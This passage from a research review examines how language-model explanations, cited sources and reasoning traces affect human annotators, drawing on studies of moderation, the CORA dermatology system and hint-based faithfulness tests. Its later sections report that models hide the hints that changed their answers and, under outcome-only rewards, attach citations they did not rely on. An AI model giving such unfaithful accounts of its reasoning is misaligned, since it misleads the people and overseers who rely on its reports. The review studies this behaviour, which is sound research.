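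P(label, reason | text) = P(label | text) × P(reason | text, label)

The model has already chosen the label when it starts on the reason, so the reason can't have influenced the choice. It is simply text that would plausibly follow that label, and after a wrong label this tends to be a plausible case for the wrong label. If the prompt asks for the reason first, the order reverses:

P(reason, label | text) = P(reason | text) × P(label | text, reason)

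The reason can now change the label, although it may still be unfaithful, as reasoning traces can be.

Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, show how easily a model can argue for either label. They asked GPT-3 to explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful, and also why the same tweet was not. One tweet said that Nazis should be banned before anyone worried about the writer's own tweets. GPT-3 explained that it was hateful because it played down the severity of Nazi ideology, and that it was not hateful because it made no derogatory statement and merely suggested what to deal with first. The researchers added "Let's think step-by-step" to some prompts, but this couldn't help GPT-3 choose a label, because the question already contained one. In *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024), researchers use this ability on purpose, having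 language models explain labels supplied to them.

The 2,400 people who took part in the GPT-3 study rated, among other things, how persuasive the reasons were, from 1 to 5:

| Tweet | Prompt | Reason for the right label | Reason for the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Plain question | 3.60 | 2.33 |
| Hateful | Step by step | 3.38 | 2.79 |
| Not hateful | Plain question | 3.03 | 3.37 |
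| Not hateful | Step by step | 3.21 | 3.27 |

For hateful tweets, the wrong reasons were clearly less convincing than the right ones, so a moderator might notice when the model had missed hate speech. For harmless tweets, the wrong reasons were slightly more convincing, so a moderator who went by persuasiveness would get no warning when the model wrongly flagged one. The gap for hateful tweets may also be smaller in practice, because the researchers asked for a wrong reason for every tweet, whereas a model's own mistakes are probably on tweets that are easy to misread.

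Wang, Hee and colleagues report that the explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets, judged against ratings from people who had seen no explanation. Some of these differences may be ordinary disagreement, because different people rated the tweets in each round and the dataset's original annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets.

### A verifier that uses the explanations

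If people can't reliably tell a good reason from a bad one, software might. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, divide the work into three steps:

1. A language model labels each text and explains the label.
2. A second model, the verifier, scores how likely each label is to be right.
3. People relabel the items with the lowest scores.

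The verifier uses 150 features, according to Megagon Labs, where some of the researchers worked. Seventy concern the input, such as how readable it is. Seven concern the label, including its raw score and the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several labels. The other 73 concern the explanation. These include simulatability, roughly how well a reader could predict the label from the explanation, and sufficiency, roughly whether the explanation contains enough to support the label.

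The verifier found wrong labels better than a baseline that used only the model's raw scores. The comparison Megagon Labs describes added the input and explanation features together, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. In Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues' work on contracts, adding highlighted words made models worse at finding errors. Written reasons may carry more information than highlights, or most of the verifier's improvement may have come from the readability of the input.

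For the third step, the researchers compared three conditions, in which annotators saw only the text, the text with the model's label, or the text with the label and the explanation. One task was natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The other was stance detection, which asks whether a text is for or against something.

On the inference task, people who saw both the label and the explanation were more accurate than people who saw only the label or had no help. On the stance task, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. More assistance made people more accurate when the model's label was right. A wrong label made people less accurate than they were with no help, and adding the explanation made no difference.

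So the explanations raised accuracy on the inference task without helping people catch the model's errors. The verifier may have done better because it was trained to catch them and could combine 150 signals, each too weak to settle a case alone. An annotator reads one explanation at a time and may never learn which earlier ones accompanied a wrong label.

This result has an awkward consequence for the third step. Megagon Labs reports the direction of the effects without their size, so the accuracy figures below are invented to follow the same pattern:

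| What annotators see | Accuracy when the label is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Overall, if 85% of labels are right | Overall, if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Text and label | 90% | 60% | 85.5% | 75% |
| Text, label and explanation | 95% | 60% | 89.8% | 77.5% |

In an ordinary batch, where 85% of the labels are right, annotators do best when they see both the label and the explanation. But a good verifier sends them a batch with many more wrong labels. If half are wrong, annotators do best with the text alone. By these figures, showing both helps only if more than 57% of the labels in the batch are right. The items a verifier selects are probably harder for people too, which would lower the figures for text alone, so a project would have to measure this on its own data. Still, a better verifier strengthens the case for hiding the labels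 it rejects.

### Advertising, vaccination posts and hate speech

The studies of more sensitive tasks mostly measured something other than accuracy. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) asked 11 volunteers, four of them legal experts, to decide whether 200 Instagram posts were sponsored. Seven worked without explanations and eight with them; four did both. The explanations consisted of key phrases and a short reason from GPT-3.5. The interface did not display the model's label, but a reason such as "features a discount code, indicating a partnership" reveals it.

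In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (Islam and Goldwasser, 2025), nine participants checked GPT-4o's analysis of 150 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. For each tweet, the model named a moral theme, such as fairness or liberty, or answered that there was none. It also identified who was acting and who was affected. The prompt put each reason after the answer it was meant to explain. Participants clicked "yes" to accept the analysis or "no" to enter their own.

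In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judged whether 2,400 posts broke the platform's rules. They saw 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with the rule each post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the relevant phrases. For example, a tag could mark "immigrants" as the target or "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

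| Study | Accuracy | Agreement among annotators | Speed | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertaglia and colleagues | Posts with a clear ad disclosure: 90.6% without explanations, 93.8% with them | All agreed on about 46.5% of posts without explanations, 54.5% with them | – | 7 of 8 felt more confident |
| Islam and Goldwasser | No independent measure | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.979 | Participants reported saving at least half the time | All found the explanations helpful |
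| Calabrese and colleagues | No significant change | – | 7.4% faster with tags, no change with rules | 84% preferred tags |

The abstract of the advertising study reports improved annotation accuracy, but the study could measure accuracy only on posts with an open disclosure such as "#ad". The percentages in the table match 29 and 30 out of 32 posts, so the improvement may be a single post. The study's main target was undisclosed advertising, for which it had no reference labels.

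The explanations brought annotators' labels closer to GPT's. The annotators' majority label matched GPT's on 85.5% of posts without explanations and 90.5% with them. Legal experts' agreement with GPT rose from 77.5% to 92%, but each figure comes from a different pair of experts. The four people who labelled the posts both with and without explanations are a better comparison. Their agreement with GPT rose from 78.5% to 87%, while the share of posts they called sponsored rose by only 1.4 points. They seem to have moved towards GPT's labels by adding some "sponsored" labels and removing others.

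Whether this improved the labels depends on how accurate the model was. Bertaglia and colleagues had tested it on 1,283 other posts, and their published scores imply that it found about 90% of the sponsored posts but also flagged nearly half of the rest. To catch undisclosed ads, they had told it to lean towards "sponsored" when uncertain. That instruction makes sense for a first screening, but an annotator reading the model's confident explanation can't see it. Bertaglia and colleagues also warn that annotators who agree may be consistently wrong.

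Islam and Goldwasser report an accuracy of 90.8% with explanations and 64.8% without them. These are the shares of GPT-4o's analyses that matched the annotators' majority verdict, so they mainly measure how often annotators accepted the analyses. The difference could mean that explanations kept annotators from rejecting many correct analyses, if about 91% were correct, or that explanations led them to accept many wrong ones, if about 65% were correct. Determining which happened would require labels from people who had never seen the model's answers.

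One example in the paper shows how an explanation can make a wrong analysis look better. A tweet said that the Pentagon would require COVID vaccines for all troops by September 15. GPT-4o labelled its theme as authority, with the explanation that the Pentagon was using its authority to protect the troops' health. But the tweet only reported a fact and didn't mention protecting anyone. Islam and Goldwasser recognised the problem and found that GPT-4o generally did worse on tweets with no moral content.

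The participants nevertheless called the explanations extremely helpful, and reported saving at least half the time and feeling over 60% less exhausted. But these are impressions, and when Schroeder and colleagues timed crowdworkers on a similarly interpretive task, suggested labels saved no time.

The experiment with moderators is the most informative about errors because Calabrese and colleagues planted some. A tenth of the posts broke no rule but came with an explanation of the supposed violation, and another tenth were real violations with a wrong explanation. One of the harmless posts quoted an insult to women to reject it, and the researchers deleted the tag that marked the rejection. Every post, with or without an explanation, came with a notice that it had been reported as potentially harmful, so the experiment isolates the effect of the explanation, which most studies of labelling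 do not.

Neither the rules nor the tags significantly changed accuracy, even on the posts with planted errors. With 25 moderators and 80 posts of each kind per condition, this result is based on about 2,000 decisions for each kind of error. The wrong explanations did not noticeably mislead the moderators, but the explanations didn't help them recognise harmless posts either. The tags did make moderators faster, saving 1.34 seconds per post out of about 18.

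Professional experience may explain why these moderators resisted wrong explanations better than the people who read GPT-3's reasons. They knew the rules well and said it was important to keep reading the whole post for context. The type of explanation may also have mattered, because a written reason can bring in claims that the post doesn't support, while a tag points to words in the post. The tags came from a dataset annotated by people, because the best published model of the time was too inaccurate. The study therefore shows the effect of good tags, but not of tags produced by a model.

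The moderators' opinions of the two formats matched the measured speeds. Only 8% said they used the rules consistently, compared with 60% for the tags, although accuracy was the same with both.

### Agreement when everyone saw the same suggestion

Annotators who accept the same suggestion will agree even if it is wrong, which inflates agreement scores such as Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

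It is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two annotators would agree on 60% of items if they worked alone. Now each sees the same suggestions, and accepts them unread on a random half of the items. Both do this on a quarter of the items, and they agree on all of those. If they still agree on 60% of the rest, their overall agreement is:

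0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70%

If each accepts 80% of the suggestions unread, agreement reaches about 86%. It has risen because the annotators read less.

In data from Schroeder and colleagues, the effect was large even without explanations. Five crowdworkers chose themes for each quote about vaccination and COVID-19. When they couldn't see the themes GPT-4 had suggested, 40% of those themes were still chosen by a majority, and 8% by all five. When they could see the suggestions, the share chosen by a majority rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. The share chosen by all five rose to 38% when the interface had already highlighted the suggestions.

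The model's measured performance rose accordingly. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people, so asking a second model to confirm a label isn't an independent check either.

The very high alpha in the vaccination study is therefore hard to interpret. Participants started from the same analysis and could accept it with one click, which by itself would produce high agreement. The task was too difficult to expect nearly perfect agreement otherwise. For one tweet, for example, one annotator accepted GPT-4o's theme of degradation, another chose harm, and a third saw no moral theme.

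Shared suggestions don't always have such a strong effect. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators checked a model's answers to whether Polish texts evoked each of 24 emotions and impressions, such as "sad" or "trustworthy". They agreed with each other and with the model on 70% to 80% of the answers. When the researchers hid the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly, though the work took about 50% longer. With two annotators and 40 texts, this is weak evidence, but the comparison is small enough that any project could run it before relying on an agreement score.

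### What counts as an error in a subjective label

The undercorrection rates reported so far all depend on knowing which labels are wrong. For many labels of opinions, emotions and offence, that depends on whose judgement counts as correct. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students judged whether 40 statements supported a position, opposed it or were neutral, and all four agreed on only 15. When a language model's labels were compared with each student's, the model was at least as close as the student to the view of the other three in 150 of 160 comparisons. A model that disagrees with the majority about such a statement may be no more wrong than a person who does. Noisy reference labels of this kind might also have hidden a benefit of explanations in the stance task.

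One solution is to define an error by a written policy. Calabrese and colleagues do this because a platform has to make a single decision about each post, however people feel about it. Someone still has to interpret the policy. Their reference labels were crowdworkers' labels adapted to Snapchat's rules, while platforms treat the decisions of professional moderators as correct. So some of the moderators' apparent mistakes may have been mistakes in the dataset.

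Other researchers ask whether a label is defensible. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) classifies subjective labels as reasonable or unreasonable. *EVADE*, by Zuo, Plank and Peng, builds on a method that uses explanations to separate errors from legitimate disagreement. In that method, several annotators label a pair of sentences and explain their choices. In a second round, they judge whether each explanation is valid. If they find none of the explanations for a label valid, the label counts as an error.

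Whether an annotator has made a mistake can depend on the standard used to judge labels. In an invented example, a comment reads "typical of them". Three of five people working alone call it hateful, while a model proposes "acceptable" and explains that "them" could be a football team. If the majority decides, the proposed label is wrong, and an annotator who accepts it has missed an error. If a valid explanation is enough, the label is correct. It is also correct under a policy that bans only attacks on a named group, whatever the explanation.

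Judging labels by their explanations is fairer to minority views, but it is risky when a language model writes the explanations, because persuasive writing like GPT-3's could get a wrong label accepted. *EVADE* uses language models both to explain and to validate, to avoid two rounds of human work. Its judgements therefore need checking against those of people who haven't read the model's explanations.

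Suggestions can also distort a dataset even when every label is defensible. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers who worked alone applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 quotes, making it the rarest personal motive for decisions about vaccination. Those who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it 19 times, making it tied for second most common. Reviewers might accept each of those 19 labels, but a health department that counted them would get a different idea of why people get vaccinated.

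## Dermatology questions: answers shown with cited sources

Unlike a model's written reason, a cited source can be independent evidence for a label, because somebody else wrote it. If a model labels a rash as rosacea and cites a clinical guideline, the annotator can compare the guideline with the case. In a dermatology experiment, Chanda and colleagues examined what physicians do with such citations, using exam questions rather than dataset labels.

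### How a system finds and cites its sources

The usual design, retrieval-augmented generation, joins a search engine to a language model. Software first cuts a library into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts each question the same way and ranks the passages by their closeness to it, often with cosine similarity:

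similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Chanda and colleagues built a system of this kind called CORA. For the exam questions, it searched 72 European guidelines and a dermatology textbook:

1. A language model planned the search and could split the question into two or three narrower ones.
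2. The software fetched the 50 closest passages.
3. The planning model judged whether they were sufficient. If not, it rewrote the query and searched again, for up to three rounds.
4. A ranking model chose the best ten passages.
5. Another model, Llama-4 Scout, read them, picked an answer and listed the numbers of the passages it had used.

Similarity measures whether a passage is about the same subject as the question, not whether it answers it. If a question asks which treatment is safe for a pregnant patient, a passage listing treatments for the same disease in adults will rank highly because it shares most of the question's vocabulary, even if it never mentions pregnancy.

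The last step can also go wrong, because the model generates its list of sources the same way it generates any other text. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a model may answer from memory and attach a citation that only looks plausible. Training can encourage this. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), models rewarded only for correct final answers kept the numbered citation format but filled in claims from memory, and 31.8% of their claims had no supporting citation.

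*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. In systems in everyday use, the cited source often doesn't support the claim. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, examined the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results for health questions. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements citing them. One summary advised the parent of a child with a bumped head to keep the child awake, but none of its cited pages gave that advice.

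### Checking a source without knowing the model

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on that document. An annotator mainly needs citations to be correct. If a model gives the right dose from its training data and then cites a guideline with the same dose, the citation is unfaithful but still confirms the answer. An unfaithful heatmap can't confirm the answer in this way, because a heatmap only describes what influenced the model.

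A guideline can also contain information that is in neither the image nor the model's output, so it can help even the ideal reader in Guo and colleagues' proof, who gains nothing from a heatmap.

The check works only if the passage settles the question. In *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026), three language models read 200 abstracts of cancer trials and labelled each trial as open to patients with localised disease, metastatic disease, both or neither. They also had to quote a supporting passage from the abstract. Software confirmed that at least 96% of the quotes were genuine. But when language models judged whether each quote supported its label, they approved only 48% to 79%, depending on which models wrote and judged the answers.

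The most common remaining error was labeling a trial "metastatic" when it accepted both groups. Even a genuine, relevant quote about patients with metastatic disease doesn't show that the trial excluded everyone else. The two human annotators disagreed about nine trials, and in seven of them the first had made the same mistake, choosing "metastatic" where the full text showed that both groups were eligible.

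A label can also be correct when its quote is poor. Gemini 3 Flash produced the most accurate labels of the three models, yet the judges approved its quotes least often.

### What 46 physicians did with CORA's answers

Chanda and colleagues recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, 43 of whom had finished their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. The researchers hid the names of the sources so that a textbook's reputation wouldn't influence the ratings. They also highlighted relevant sentences, using a model that wasn't given CORA's answer.

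| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Accuracy therefore rose from 521/736, or 70.8%, to 608/736, or 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse.

The result looks different when we separate CORA's right answers from its wrong ones. The published counts are enough to calculate this:

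| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right alone | Physicians right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52.2% | 33.7% |

When CORA was wrong, 61 of the 92 final answers were wrong too. Undercorrection was therefore at most 66%, since some physicians may have chosen a different wrong answer. The physicians would have scored 87.5% if they had accepted every answer from CORA, which is higher than they actually scored with its help.

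Chanda and colleagues then divided the decisions by whether the physician had judged at least one passage supportive:

| | At least one passage judged supportive | None judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 93/121 = 76.9% | 17/50 = 34.0% |
| Resistance to incorrect advice | 8/23 = 34.8% | 23/25 = 92.0% |

Physicians whose first answer was right gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when the sources seemed to support a wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 cases when the sources didn't seem to.

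Adding the columns together hides this. Overall adoption was 110/171, or 64.3%, and overall resistance was 31/48, or 64.6%, which suggests that physicians handled good and bad advice equally well. Overall accuracy hides it too, because CORA was usually right when it disagreed with a physician. Among the answers that seemed supported, the physicians gained 93 right answers and lost 15. (Of the other eight they lost, two were to wrong advice that seemed unsupported. In the remaining six cases, CORA had agreed with their first answer.)

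Average accuracy would rise even with a much worse system. Suppose there are 100 disagreements in which either the physician or CORA is right, and CORA's answer seems supported. If CORA is right in 84 of them, as in the experiment, physicians gain about 65 right answers and lose 10. If it is right in only 50, they gain about 38 and lose 33, so accuracy still rises even though they give up two thirds of the right answers that CORA contradicts.

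### How informative the sources were

The ratings did contain information about errors. The published figures imply that physicians found a supportive passage for 81% of CORA's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. The chance that an answer was wrong was therefore 12.5% overall, 8% when physicians found a supportive passage, and 27% when they didn't.

Three physicians rated the sources for 192 of the questions, and their ratings are useful for choosing which answers to review again. By majority vote, 38 answers had no supportive passage, and 13 of those were wrong, whereas a random 38 would include about five wrong answers. But the other 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers had at least one passage that the majority rated supportive, so rechecking only the unsupported answers would have missed nearly half the errors.

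Switching to an apparently supported answer was also a reasonable policy for the physicians. In 144 cases, a physician and CORA disagreed, one of them was right, and CORA's answer seemed supported. CORA was right in 121 of these. Under Fok and Weld's strategy-graded reliance, switching would count as appropriate in all 144, including the 23 where it meant replacing a right answer with a wrong one. In a labelling project, though, a second reviewer who finds the same passages convincing may leave such errors in place.

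Agnoli and colleagues found no such link in Google's health summaries. How well the cited pages supported a summary's statements was unrelated to how accurate the summary was by physicians' criteria. Software did the checking and grading in that study, and each summary contained many statements, so the studies aren't directly comparable. But projects shouldn't assume that supported answers are more accurate without testing this on their own system.

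### Did apparent support cause the mistakes?

The physicians decided which passages were supportive after seeing CORA's answer, so support was not randomly assigned. A physician who already found the answer persuasive might have read the passage generously and then switched, in which case the rating would be a result of being persuaded, not the cause. The instructions told physicians to judge support separately from correctness, but they may not have managed to.

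The apparently supported errors might also have come from harder questions, on which physicians were less sure of themselves. Before seeing CORA's wrong answers, physicians were right in 23 of the 46 cases where they later found support and in 25 of the 46 where they didn't, so the two groups were about equally hard by this measure. However, it counts a lucky guess the same as a firm diagnosis, and people give up guesses more easily.

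The groups are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The 95% confidence intervals for resistance are 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it. These intervals account for each physician answering several questions, but not for several physicians answering the same question. At least 72 of the 92 decisions where CORA's answer was wrong came from 24 questions, so a few misleading passages could explain much of the effect.

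Chanda and colleagues write that no source could truly have supported an incorrect answer. That seems too strong, because the questions ask for the single best answer, and a passage can correctly state that a treatment works even when the answer key lists a different one as best. Answer keys can also be out of date. Some physicians may have read the passage correctly and been misled because it didn't mention the alternatives.

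The experiment also had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources, and no group that reconsidered its first answers without seeing CORA's, so it can't show how much of the gain or harm came from the citations.

### Experiments that assigned sources at random

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did vary whether answers came with sources. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. When the answers had no explanation, adding three links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%.

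Kim and colleagues' result is better evidence that sources can help people catch errors, and it is compatible with the physicians' results. The links in their study led to real pages that were mostly accurate, so the pages tended to contradict the wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues' physicians also resisted wrong advice well when they saw that the sources didn't support it. The danger Chanda and colleagues identified is passages that appear to agree with the error, and Kim and colleagues didn't test those separately.

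Many people never look at the sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants didn't click any links. When the model's answer was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't, though more careful people may have clicked more. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that citations increased people's stated trust in a chatbot even when the links came from unrelated questions. Participants checked the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any. Chanda and colleagues required physicians to rate every passage, so their results show what can happen even when people read the sources.

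The task in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) was the closest to ordinary labelling. In it, 162 crowdworkers checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the details were wrong. Each participant saw the full article, three passages retrieved from it, or an explanation written by a language model.

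| Aid | Overall accuracy | Wrong details caught (calculated) | Correct details accepted (calculated) | Time per detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 74% | 91% | 46 seconds |
| Retrieved passages | 83.1% | 81% | 84% | 33 seconds |
| Written explanation | 80.8% | 40% | 98% | 25 seconds |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people with the written explanation missed far more errors. The researchers had told them that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct, but had actually asked the model to justify each answer. A more honest description might have made people more careful.

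The passages worked well partly because the researchers had a model invent wrong details that the article contradicted, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. CORA chose its wrong answers after reading the passages it then cited, so those passages were more likely to contain something that seemed to fit. Labelling projects that use retrieval will face errors like CORA's, so tests with invented errors may make passages seem to protect against mistakes better than they do.

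### What a decisive test would vary

Chanda and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation independently. For each question, some physicians would see a right answer and others a wrong one. Either answer would come with a passage that supports it, one that only matches its topic, one that contradicts it, or no passage. Because different physicians would see the same question with different evidence, the question's difficulty couldn't explain the results.

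A wrong answer with a passage that supports it is the hardest combination to construct. Researchers would have to use a passage such as an outdated guideline or a true statement that omits the better alternative. A group that reconsidered its own answers without seeing the model's would show how much reconsidering alone contributes. The experiment would also need many more wrong answers from the model, because only 48 of the original experiment's 736 decisions involved a physician who was initially right and then received wrong advice.

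### From exam questions to labels

In both a multiple-choice question and a labelling task, a person picks one option from a fixed list and someone scores the choice against a reference. But exam writers include the facts needed to choose the best answer, whereas a patient's record may leave them out. An exam question also usually tests medical knowledge, which a textbook passage can supply directly. An annotator labelling a record needs evidence from the record itself, because even a perfect description of rosacea in a guideline doesn't show that the patient has it. The annotator may also need a guideline to interpret that evidence.

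The retrieval system also had an easier task in this experiment than it would in a labelling project. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA had classified its passages as sufficient, which was 45.5% of the original pool. A labelling tool that cites sources for every item would also have to handle the rest, perhaps by showing the annotator a message that it found no adequate source. The physicians rated sources for 16 questions, and annotators with hundreds of items may read sources less carefully.

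Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should indicate whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject. A labelling interface could also ask annotators whether the passage rules out the other labels. For the cancer trials, annotators would look for a sentence that excludes patients with localised disease, and if they found none, they would have a reason to open the full text.

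## Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations of language-model answers

Citations give an annotator something outside the model to check. Many language models also write out their reasoning steps before they answer. If a model mislabels a record because it misread a date, an annotator might spot the mistake in those steps. This works only if the steps include whatever decided the label and the annotator notices when a step is wrong. Experiments on both conditions have used exam questions, factual claims and moral judgements instead of dataset labels, though marking a claim as true or false is close to labelling it.

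An interface can show a reasoning trace (written before the answer), a summary of that trace, or a post-hoc explanation (written after the answer), and the three look much alike. A summary may leave out the step that went wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries, not the traces themselves.

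### What traces leave out

To test whether a trace reports what determined an answer, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. If the trace in such a case never mentions the hint, it leaves out the deciding factor.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). They added misleading cues to prompts, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces, have the same problem. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time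 and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Five kinds of written hint changed 10,276 answers. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each trace relied on the hint. As a second scoring method, Young used software that searched the traces for telltale words and passed the remaining traces to a panel of three models.

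| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question gave it as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expected it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
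| It came from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Nearly every trace contained a word like "professor", but Claude found that only about half of them relied on the professor's opinion. A trace might, for example, include the professor's opinion and a statement that the model will work the problem out independently, followed by reasons for the professor's answer. A reader would see the hint but misunderstand its role.

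The rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale as judged by Claude, and larger models didn't consistently score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. A project therefore can't judge how complete its model's traces are from any single figure.

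The first row of the table matters most for labelling. A labelling tool may give a model earlier labels as context, either the model's own or someone else's. If the model repeats an earlier label but gives only reasons from the text in its trace, an annotator will mistake the repetition for an independent judgement.

The explanation that accompanies the final answer leaves out even more than the trace does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the trace and the final answer separately for words related to the hint, in nearly the same set of cases. Such words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its traces but in none of its answers. The method is crude, because words like "source" or "evaluation" can appear in a long trace for other reasons. But the gap is large enough that an annotator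 who sees only the final explanation probably learns less about what influenced the label than one who sees the trace.

### Exam problems too hard for the reader

An incomplete trace can still help if it contains a mistake that readers can see. Palod and colleagues tested whether people could use traces this way to judge if an answer was right. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of them wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for every correct judgement.

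Five groups of 25 people saw the answer. One group saw only the answer, one also saw the full trace, and one also saw a summary of the trace by a second model. The other two groups also saw explanations that a third model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards. One of these groups read arguments that the answer was right, and the other read arguments both for and against it, which Palod and colleagues call a dual explanation.

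| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The last column measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepted both equally often would have a gap of zero.

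Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations make people accept answers regardless of correctness, and that only the dual explanation helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports this only in part. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so people distinguished them as well as they did with the dual explanation. The summary raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

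The dual explanation did have the lowest undercorrection, at 47%, but this advantage is uncertain. Each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgements, and the paper reports no significance tests for them. People accepted about seven fewer wrong answers with the dual explanation than with no explanation. A rough 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 21 percentage points fewer to 7 points more, but it ignores that each person gave several answers.

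The best aid also depended on whether people said they could solve the problem. When they said they couldn't, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the trace, 56.7% with the dual explanation and 46.7% with no explanation. When they said they knew the answer at once, those shown no explanation did best, judging 80.0% correctly, though there were few such cases.

Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said the same of only 56.5% of the traces. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't.

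The published rates imply that 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. This difference is small, like the one in case A of the first section, and people reacted to it far too strongly.

### What the case against an answer looks like

The prompt for a dual explanation contains the problem, the proposed answer, and instructions to give reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect, with up to 250 words for each. It doesn't indicate whether the answer is right.

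The paper's example asks for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + e^x) from −π/2 to π/2. The AI's answer, π²/4 − 2, is correct. The case for it uses a standard trick. Replacing x with −x gives a second version of the same integral, and adding the two removes the exponential, because:

1/(1 + e^x) + 1/(1 + e^(−x)) = 1

The function x² cos x has the same value at x and −x, so what remains is:

integral from 0 to π/2 of x² cos x = π²/4 − 2 × (integral from 0 to π/2 of x sin x) = π²/4 − 2 × 1

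The case against the answer lists things that could have gone wrong:

- Someone might have misapplied the symmetry trick.
- If the integral of x sin x came out as −1 instead of 1, the answer would be π²/4 + 2, which is another of the options.
- Forgetting a factor of one half would give π²/2 − 4, which isn't an option.
- Software might have miscalculated the exponential part.

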